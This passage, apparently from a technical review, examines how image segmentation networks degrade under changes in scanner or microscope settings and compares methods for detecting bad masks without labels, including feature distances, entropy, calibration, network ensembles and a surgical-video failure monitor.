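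Rankings of network designs do not carry over between kinds of image. Lu, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Determines Optimal Architecture in Materials Segmentation*, trained six combinations of backbone and decoder (the part that turns features into a mask) on seven sets of materials images. The same backbone was always best, but the best decoder was U-Net on five sets and DeepLabV3+ on the other two, which contain difficult images of fractures or corrosion cracks. The margins are uncertain because the published IoU is higher than the Dice score for four of the sets, which is impossible when both are calculated from the same masks. The study did not test the networks under a shift in measurement conditions. But if the best design varies among materials images, a robustness ranking from street scenes is weak evidence of how designs will rank on microscope images.

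The comparison between the MSD-net and U-Net of Larsen's team is still the most useful one for acquisition shifts in microscopy, because it expresses the difference between the two designs as a dose.

### Large pretrained models

A developer can start from a general-purpose model already trained on millions of images instead of training one from scratch. *Clinical utility of foundation models in musculoskeletal MRI for biomarker fidelity* (Hoyer, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models on 913 MRI scans of knees, hips, shoulders, spines and thighs. The models were SAM, its successor SAM2, and MedSAM, a version of SAM trained on about 1.5 million medical images with masks.

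Pretraining on medical images did not make a model more reliable on these scans. Without further training, MedSAM, the medically pretrained model, scored a Dice of 0.32 on shoulder scans, against 0.55 for SAM and 0.68 for SAM2. Fine-tuning (further training on labelled scans of the kind to be segmented) raised scores on every dataset, by a median of 0.14, and left little difference between the three models. All these scores depend on prompting the models with boxes drawn around the correct masks. When a detection network supplied the boxes instead, mean Dice fell by 0.05 to 0.11 on the five datasets tested.

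The team then found that Dice scores were higher with finer pixels and a larger flip angle (the angle by which the scanner tips the tissue's magnetisation), and slightly lower with a longer echo time. The echo time result contrasts with the FLAIR stress test, in which nnU-Net found lesions better as the echo time rose towards 150 milliseconds. The two results can both be right, because a longer echo time makes lesions stand out in the brain but also weakens the signal, which may matter more for thin cartilage.

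Posselt's team changed the echo time while keeping the patients the same, whereas Hoyer and colleagues compared existing collections that differ in many ways at once. Hoyer and colleagues warn that the settings are partly confounded with the body part, the labels and the difficulty of the task. Their fine-tuned models had Dice scores of 0.98 on hip scans but only 0.81 to 0.88 on two small knee collections. If the knee collections used longer echo times, Dice would appear to fall with echo time even if echo time had no effect. The direction of the associations in Hoyer's comparison can suggest which setting to test first, but their size should not be used to calculate a working range.

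After fine-tuning on all the collections together, the scores depended less on the settings. Training on a wider range should have this effect, but the change could also have arisen because most scores were then close to the maximum, which left less room for any setting to make a difference.

Knee scans reconstructed from one eighth of the usual measurements provide a more direct test because the team withheld them from training. The following table gives the Dice scores for cartilage.

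| Model | Full scans | Undersampled scans | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 0.653 | 0.605 | 0.048 |
| SAM2 | 0.600 | 0.563 | 0.037 |
| MedSAM | 0.425 | 0.418 | 0.007 |
| SAM2, fine-tuned | 0.922 | 0.871 | 0.051 |

Hoyer and colleagues describe the fine-tuned model's loss of accuracy as small, but it was at least as large as the losses of the models without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning produced far better masks than the other models on both sets, but it did not make the model less sensitive to the change in settings. MedSAM lost the least accuracy, mainly because its accuracy was low to begin with.

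### Does accuracy on familiar images predict accuracy under a shift?

If it did, a developer could simply choose the network with the best test score. The strongest case for this comes from image classification. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues compared many classifiers on familiar and shifted test sets, and found that the two accuracies often lie close to a straight line once both are transformed:

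Φ⁻¹(a_shifted) ≈ k · Φ⁻¹(a_familiar) + b.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and k and b depend on the two test sets. For example, if k is 1 and b is −1, a classifier with an accuracy of 0.90 on familiar images will have about 0.61 on the shifted images, and one with 0.95 will have about 0.74. Under this rule, the network that is more accurate on familiar images is also more accurate after the shift, although both lose accuracy. A more robust network lies above the line, meaning that it is more accurate on shifted images than its accuracy on familiar images predicts.

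Miller and colleagues also found that the relationship was much weaker for some synthetic corruptions of small photographs and for a collection of tissue images from different hospitals. These cases are the most like an acquisition shift, so the rule is least dependable for the changes that users of scanners and microscopes would need it to cover.

Evidence is mixed on how closely a segmentation network's familiar accuracy tracks its worst-case accuracy under corruption. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports "some correlation" between the two in its detailed analysis but a strong one in its summary. A correlation across 76 networks is also of little use for choosing between the best few, because such a collection includes old and new networks with very different scores, and a weak old network will usually do worse on any test.

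Networks that score almost equally on familiar scans can differ much more when conditions change. When Chen and colleagues compared networks trained with different steps omitted, scores for the right ventricle varied by 0.017 on the UK Biobank scans and by 0.175 on the French scans. The network trained without flips had the highest UK Biobank score but came third of five on the French scans. The older and newer networks at the start of this section had the same UK Biobank scores to two decimal places on all three heart structures, so those scores could not have shown which network would do better on the French scans.

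Changes to the training images can even reverse how networks rank on clean and corrupted images. DeepLabV3+ with ordinary training beat the version trained on painted images by 11 points on clean street scenes but lost to it by 14 under corruption. Accuracy under familiar conditions is therefore a reasonable way to discard poor networks, but a developer needs test images from at least one other setting to choose among the good ones.

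### Raising the curve or flattening it

A training choice can improve scores under a shift by raising the whole degradation curve or by reducing the gap, which is the score on familiar images minus the score on shifted ones. The following table compares four choices in this respect.

| Choice | Familiar score | Shifted score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling (right ventricle, Dice) | 0.86 → 0.88 | 0.58 → 0.75 | 0.29 → 0.13 |
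| Wider U-Net (right ventricle, Dice) | 0.87 → 0.90 | 0.67 → 0.82 | 0.20 → 0.08 |
| 16 painted cells (streets, mIoU) | 0.74 → 0.63 | 0.20 → 0.34 | 0.54 → 0.29 |
| Fine-tuning SAM2 (knee cartilage, Dice) | 0.60 → 0.92 | 0.56 → 0.87 | 0.04 → 0.05 |

Resampling and a wider network mainly reduced the accuracy gap between conditions. Painting reduced it too, but also lowered accuracy on uncorrupted images. Fine-tuning raised both scores and left the gap about the same. The more useful effect depends on how the user defines the working range. If cartilage masks need a Dice of at least 0.85, the fine-tuned model passes on both kinds of scan and the original model on neither, even though the original lost less accuracy between them. If a street-scene network needs an mIoU of 65%, the painted DeepLabV3+ falls short even on uncorrupted images.

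Two scores per curve cannot show whether a smaller gap means that accuracy falls more gradually or that it falls just as steeply but starts falling further from the training conditions. In the contrast test, painting seems to have moved the start of the drop further from the training conditions without changing its steepness.

The best-supported choice is to remove known differences before the image reaches the network, by matching pixel size and correcting brightness. The cardiac experiment isolated the effect of resampling and tested it on 699 patients from other hospitals, and the illumination correction in micrographs supports the same principle with a different instrument. Random scaling has nearly as much support, but only from the cardiac experiment. Both choices barely reduce accuracy on familiar images. The main weakness of the evidence is that Chen and colleagues trained only one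 network for each variant, but the largest effects are probably too big for variation between training runs to explain.

Hamscher and colleagues tested training on borrowed textures in street scenes, repeating each experiment three times with two network designs. The infrared study found large gains on real images for some networks. It is well established that the method lowers accuracy on clean images and that its benefit varies with the network. None of these studies tested it on a scanner or microscope setting.

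Fine-tuning a large pretrained model on local scans reliably raises accuracy, but there is little evidence that it makes the model less sensitive to scan settings. The pattern for transformer backbones holds across many networks, but the networks compared differ in size, age and pretraining as well as design. The evidence for removing skip connections is the weakest, because it comes from 16 tests that split almost evenly.

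## Noticing failure when there are no correct labels

Even a well-trained network will sometimes receive images from outside its working range, and in routine use nobody draws the correct masks that would reveal the loss of accuracy. The most dangerous result is a silent failure, in which the network assigns high confidence to a bad mask. Users can check for warning signs in ways that range from reading the settings stored with the image, which takes the least effort, to training a second model to estimate the quality of each mask, which takes the most.

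Recorded settings and image features can show whether an image is unusual compared with the training images, while confidence, disagreement between networks and quality estimates are meant to show whether the mask is bad. People often confuse these two questions. In 2024, Zenk and colleagues tested U-Nets on medical scans from new hospitals and scanner makers. Accuracy dropped on average, but some of these scans still got good masks. The networks also produced bad masks on ordinary scans, especially of kidney tumours and Covid-19 lesions.

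### Checking whether an image is unusual

If a laboratory has already tested the range of settings in which a network works, software could flag any new image outside that range, such as a FLAIR scan with an echo time below 127 milliseconds. This check misses changes that don't appear in the settings, such as the uneven illumination that caused networks to fail between microscope sessions.

Simple measurements on the image can detect some of these changes. *A quality assurance framework for real-time monitoring of deep learning segmentation models* measures how similar the image's learned features are to those of familiar images, how much its brightness differs from theirs, and how noisy it is. A regression model then predicts segmentation accuracy from these measurements.

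A more general check measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*, did this with a network that had already finished training:

1. Pass patches of the training images through the network and take the features at the end of its contracting half.
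2. Average neighbouring values until fewer than 10,000 numbers remain for each patch. Call this list z.
3. Calculate the mean μ of these lists and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together.
4. For each patch of a new image, calculate D = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ), known as the Mahalanobis distance.
5. Average the distances over the image, and flag it if the result exceeds the value that covers 95% of the training images.

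The covariance matters because a combination of features can be unusual even when each feature is normal. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but D is about 1 for the first and 20 for the second. The calculation is fast. With 10,000 features, estimating Σ took about 80 seconds on a desktop processor, and each distance took 0.05 seconds.

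González and colleagues trained an nnU-Net on 160 chest CT scans to outline Covid-19 lesions, and tested it on 70 scans from two other collections. Only 4% of these scans passed as familiar when judged by the distance, compared with 77% to 90% for each of six checks based on the network's output. The comparison favours the distance, because the output checks are designed to detect uncertain masks, not unusual scans. Checking the recorded settings might also have worked well, since the average slice spacing was 4.8 millimetres in the training collection and 8 and 1 millimetres in the other two.

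The team repeated the test on MRI scans of the hippocampus and the prostate, and accuracy also fell on scans from other collections. The distance separated all the unfamiliar scans from the familiar ones. The output checks were inconsistent. Uncertainty measured by switching off random parts of the network separated unfamiliar from familiar prostate scans almost perfectly, but on the hippocampus it tended to be lower for unfamiliar scans.

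The method flagged many lung scans for their large distances even though the network had segmented them well, and it missed familiar scans with bad masks, for instance where the lesions were very small. In one in-house collection, it gave similar distances to 50 Covid-19 patients and 50 patients with other lung conditions, although the masks were much worse for the second group. The cutoff can also fail. The published error rates imply that, with a different network design, it flagged about three quarters of the familiar test scans.

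Lu and colleagues use the detection of unusual images to decide whether a network for materials images is ready for use. In their example, the network passes because the detector's area under the ROC curve exceeds 0.95. That score measures how well the detector separates unusual images from familiar ones, but it does not measure the accuracy of the masks. The divergence between image sets that Rangel DaCosta and Scott calculated for simulated micrographs has the same limitation.

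### The network's own confidence

A network's probabilities cost nothing extra to obtain. The usual summary is the entropy of each pixel,

H = −Σ p_k log p_k,

averaged over the image. With two classes, H is 0.69 when both have a probability of 0.5 and 0.06 when one has 0.99. It measures only how decided the output is, so a pixel that is wrong at 0.99 looks exactly as safe as one that is right at 0.99.

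The average also depends on the size of the object, because pixels along its edge are usually uncertain even in a good mask. A disc with three times the radius has three times as much edge, so its image has a higher average entropy even if the mask is just as good. Ignoring a band around the edge reduces this effect. In Zenk's comparison, ignoring the band gave small improvements on some datasets. The plain average was usually among the worst ways to summarise confidence.

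Entropy can fall as a mask gets worse. Suppose a segmentation network's outputs drift towards the class shares in its training data, as Kang's team observed in other kinds of network. If particles filled 20% of the training pixels, every pixel ends up with an entropy of 0.50, which is an obvious warning. If lesions filled only 1%, every pixel ends up at 0.06, and the network returns an empty mask with apparent confidence. Average entropy can then be lower than it was for a good mask, because the pixels along the lesion's edge are no longer uncertain.

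Calibration is meant to adjust a network's probabilities so that about 80% of the pixels with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the softmax inputs by a constant T, which developers choose on a small labelled set. With two classes whose inputs differ by 4, a T of 2 lowers the confidence from 0.98 to 0.88. Since T is the same for every pixel, the most confident pixels in a two-class mask remain the most confident, including those that are wrong.

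A correction fitted on clean images may not suit corrupted ones. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues, 2026) fitted several corrections on 50 clean street scenes and applied them unchanged to scenes with noise, blur, fog, compression or altered brightness. The results below are averaged over five networks and use a correction that sets a separate temperature for each pixel. The calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over confidence levels.

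| Test images | Dice | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.4% | 0.029 |
| Mild corruption | 78.4% | 0.078 |
| Strong corruption | 70.2% | 0.090 |

Under mild corruption, Dice fell by one point but the calibration error more than doubled, so the confidence values became much less reliable before the masks became much less accurate. Calibrating was still worthwhile, because the calibration error stayed below the 0.122 that the same five networks had on clean images without any correction.

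Averaging five networks raised Dice at every level of corruption but did not reliably correct the confidence values. Some of the more flexible confidence corrections also change the mask. Under strong corruption, one of them relabelled 11.1% of the pixels, and Dice was 57.7%, compared with 68.2% for a version that could not change the mask. A laboratory that only wants better confidence values should choose a correction that preserves the mask.

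### Disagreement between networks

Several networks trained on the same images with different random seeds often agree where the image is clear and differ where it is not. The average Dice score over all pairs of their masks measures this agreement. Three networks whose pairs score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 have an average agreement of 0.6. Five networks give ten pairs, but training and running them takes about five times as much computation as training and running one.

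Running a single network several times with random parts switched off approximates this with less computation. *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (2026) describes another method, which replaces the mean and spread of a new scan's features with those of several training scans, much as the painting method did with textures, and checks how much the mask changes. If changing the style alone alters the mask, the method prioritizes the case for review.

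Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the networks make. Zenk and colleagues show a kidney scan on which all five networks marked the same wrong region, so the failure went undetected. Networks trained on the same data can easily share a weakness, and any mistake in how software prepares the images affects them all. If every network misses the lesion completely, their empty masks agree perfectly and this check gives no warning.

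### Estimating mask quality with a second model

Another approach is to predict the Dice score itself. An early method, reverse classification accuracy, trains a second segmentation method on the new image and its predicted mask, tests it on reference images with known masks, and takes the best score as the estimate. This assumes that a second method trained on a bad mask will segment the reference images badly. *Real-time Prediction of Segmentation Quality* (2018) reports that this process took about 11 minutes per case, and replaces it with a network that estimates the score from the image and mask in milliseconds.

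Such a network needs examples of good and bad masks with known scores, and it can fail under a shift just as the segmentation network can. In Zenk's comparison, it often came third but did worse on the prostate and Covid-19 scans. The prostate collection had only 26 training scans, and both test sets included scans from other hospitals. Training on data from many centres may partly help. *FetMRQC* (2023), which describes a tool that grades the quality of fetal brain MRI scans instead of their masks, reports reliable results on most scanners after such training, while the results of networks trained on uniform data varied widely.

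*Quality Control for Medical Image Segmentation Under Domain Shift with Heteroscedastic Regression* (Lennartz and Schultz, 2026) predicts both the expected accuracy of a mask and the uncertainty of that prediction. ("Heteroscedastic" means that the uncertainty can differ from case to case.) Suppose two scans each have an expected Dice score of 0.80, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.20. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that the true score is below 0.70 is about 2% for the first and 31% for the second. A hospital can choose both the Dice score it needs and how certain it wants to be that a mask reaches that score.

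Lennartz and Schultz report that this method filters out bad masks more reliably than score agreement, a rival method, and keeps substantially more good masks than entropy or the detection of unusual images. The second result addresses the main weakness of González's distance, which flagged many good masks.

### Comparing the checks on bad masks

Zenk and colleagues compared the main approaches on six sets of scans. They ranked the masks in each set by confidence and calculated the average error (1 − Dice) of the masks a user would accept at each possible cutoff. The final score is the average over all cutoffs, and lower is better.

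If a check ranks four masks with Dice scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 in that order, the average error is 0.10 for the first mask, 0.10 for the first two, 0.13 for the first three and 0.30 for all four. The score is the mean of these averages, 0.16. If the check puts the worst mask first and keeps the others in order, the score rises to 0.47. Better segmentation also lowers the score, so it reflects the quality of both the segmentation and the check.

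Agreement among five networks was the best method overall, closely followed by agreement among repeated runs of one network. On two datasets, agreement among five networks beat the average entropy of a single network by more than 0.1. The Mahalanobis distance was the best method for recognising unusual scans on most datasets, but it was not among the best for finding bad masks. A laboratory that chooses a monitor by how well it detects unusual scans could therefore pick the wrong one for finding bad masks.

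### A monitor for surgical video

*Beyond Uncertainty* (Pham, Cao and Huynh, 2026) combines several kinds of cue in TCSR-Monitor, a monitor for networks that outline instruments in surgical video. It calculates 22 numbers from each frame and its masks, without access to the network's internals.

| Kind of cue | What it includes | Share of importance |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence (7) | Mean probability of the marked pixels, entropy, share of very uncertain pixels | 57.9% |
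| Image quality (4) | Brightness, sharpness, contrast, glare | 20.6% |
| Shape (6) | Area, number of separate pieces, length of outline, elongation | 16.5% |
| Change over time (5) | Overlap with the previous mask, movement of its centre, change in area | 5.0% |

A set of decision trees turns these cues into a risk between 0 and 1, and the monitor raises an alarm if the risk exceeds a cutoff. Calculating the cues takes about half a millisecond per frame. Pham and colleagues trained the monitor on frames with known masks, some of them deliberately degraded. They counted a predicted mask as failed if its IoU was below 0.5 or, in a stricter version, below 0.75.

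The team fine-tuned a U-Net on seven recorded operations to do the segmentation. They tested the monitor on 825 frames from three other operations, degrading each frame in six ways at five severities, which gave 24,750 degraded frames. To test the monitor on unfamiliar degradation, they trained it on five kinds and tested it on the sixth. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, the chance that the monitor assigns a failed frame a higher risk than a good one.

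| Degradation left out of training | Monitor | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.801 | 0.331 |
| Contrast | 0.912 | 0.839 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.806 | 0.455 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.811 | 0.319 |
| JPEG compression | 0.773 | 0.444 |
| Motion blur | 0.779 | 0.497 |
| Average | 0.814 | 0.481 |

The average was almost as high as the 0.827 reached when the monitor was trained on all six kinds of degradation, so the monitor had not simply memorised particular ones. Entropy detected failures less well than guessing for every kind except contrast. Under noise and brightness changes, failed frames usually had lower entropy than good ones, possibly because masks with missing instruments have fewer uncertain edge pixels.

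A monitor could score well just by recognising degraded frames, since they fail more often. Pham and colleagues therefore also compared good and failed masks among degraded frames only, where the monitor scored 0.946 and entropy 0.594. This only partly solves the problem, because severely degraded frames fail more often than mildly degraded ones. Comparing frames of the same severity better measures how well the monitor recognises a bad mask. In that comparison, the monitor scored between 0.81 and 0.86, and entropy scored between 0.37 and 0.51.

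With a single cutoff for all frames, set so that the monitor missed 10% of failures overall, the monitor missed half of the failures under the mildest degradation.

| Severity | Failures missed, one cutoff | Failures missed, separate cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 9.3% |
| 2 | 22.5% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 6.1% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 9.9% |

Separate cutoffs for each severity evened out the misses but raised false alarms at severity 1 from 12.8% to 58.7% of good masks. They also require knowing the severity of each frame. The team knew it because they had added the degradation themselves, but in an operating theatre it would have to be estimated. In another test with a single cutoff, the monitor flagged 40.4% of good masks at severity 3. Pham and colleagues conclude that the alarms are not yet ready for clinical use.

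The advantage over confidence is also smaller than the comparison with entropy suggests. A monitor trained the same way on the confidence cues alone did only modestly worse on unfamiliar degradations, which means much of the gain comes from learning to combine those cues. On SAM2, which failed on 51.2% of frames under the stricter definition, plain entropy did better than the full monitor (0.988 against 0.930) because SAM2's bad masks were usually uncertain ones.

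On undegraded frames, the monitor scored 0.793 and entropy 0.483 under the stricter definition. But only 57 frames failed, and the frames came from three operations, so the monitor's 95% interval is wide, from 0.69 to 0.99. All the degradations were synthetic, and a labelling error prevented a check of the results on a second collection.

### Testing a monitor along the degradation curve

*Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) points out that a quality score alone does not determine how many errors will get past a reviewer. In an invented example, a network segments 1,000 scans and fails on 100. A monitor catches 80% of the failures, missing 20, and wrongly flags 10% of the good masks. After a change of protocol, the network fails on 400 of 1,000 scans and the monitor catches only half of the failures, so it misses 200.

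| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 80 | 200 |
| Failures missed | 20 | 200 |
| False alarms | 90 | 60 |
| Total alarms | 170 | 260 |
| Bad masks among those not flagged | 2.4% | 27% |

Missed failures rise tenfold, but alarms rise by only about half. If the monitor had still detected 80% of failures, it would have missed 80, so most of the increase in missed failures comes from the monitor and not from the network.

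Estimating the failure rate from the alarm count would also give too low a figure. If f is the share of scans that fail, the expected alarm rate at the original detection rates is 0.8f + 0.1(1 − f). Setting this equal to 0.26 gives f ≈ 0.23, or about 230 failures, when the actual number is 400.

A monitor therefore has to be tested the same way as the network. The tester should fix the monitor's cutoff in advance, run it at every setting on the degradation curve, and record the share of failures it misses and the share of good masks it flags. Settings just outside the working range matter most, because failures begin to increase there while the images still look almost normal. As in Pham's test, the monitor's training images should not include the kind of change under test, or the test will overstate how well the monitor works.

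### Is gradual failure harder to notice?

Two of these studies suggest that failures may be harder to detect when the images have changed only slightly. González and colleagues added artefacts such as noise, blur and ghost images to their familiar lung scans at three strengths. The distance grew with the strength of the artefacts, and it flagged most of the heavily altered scans. Most of the bad masks it missed came from weakly altered scans. Pham's monitor likewise missed half of the failures at the lowest severity and a twentieth at the highest.

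Both results show that a failure is harder to notice when the image has changed little, but neither study compared a network that fails gradually with one that fails suddenly. A network that declines gradually probably produces more of these hard-to-notice failures, because some of its masks become wrong while the images still look familiar. However, a sudden collapse after a tiny change in focus would be just as hard to detect with a check for unusual images.

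Pham's results also suggest that the cutoff causes much of the difficulty. The monitor ranked failed frames above good ones nearly as well at severity 1 as at severity 5 (0.81 against 0.83). The risks were probably lower overall at severity 1, so fewer failures reached the common cutoff. Some of the misses may also matter little in practice, because the masks were only just bad enough to count as failures. Reporting how bad the missed masks were would show whether this explains the pattern.

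Even when people inspect the masks, a gradual decline is harder to notice than a sudden one. Suppose a laboratory checks 20 masks a week, normally finds about 10% bad, and investigates if six or more are bad. If the network is stable, this happens by chance in about one week in ninety. If the failure rate jumps to 40%, the laboratory has an 87% chance of noticing in the first week. If the rate rises gradually, the chance is still only 7% in a week when it has reached 15%. Adding up the results over several weeks would reveal a slow decline sooner.

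A direct comparison would need two networks that lose the same accuracy over the same range of settings, one gradually and one in a narrow drop. The tester could then run the same monitor on both, with an equal number of images at every setting, and count the bad masks it missed for each network.
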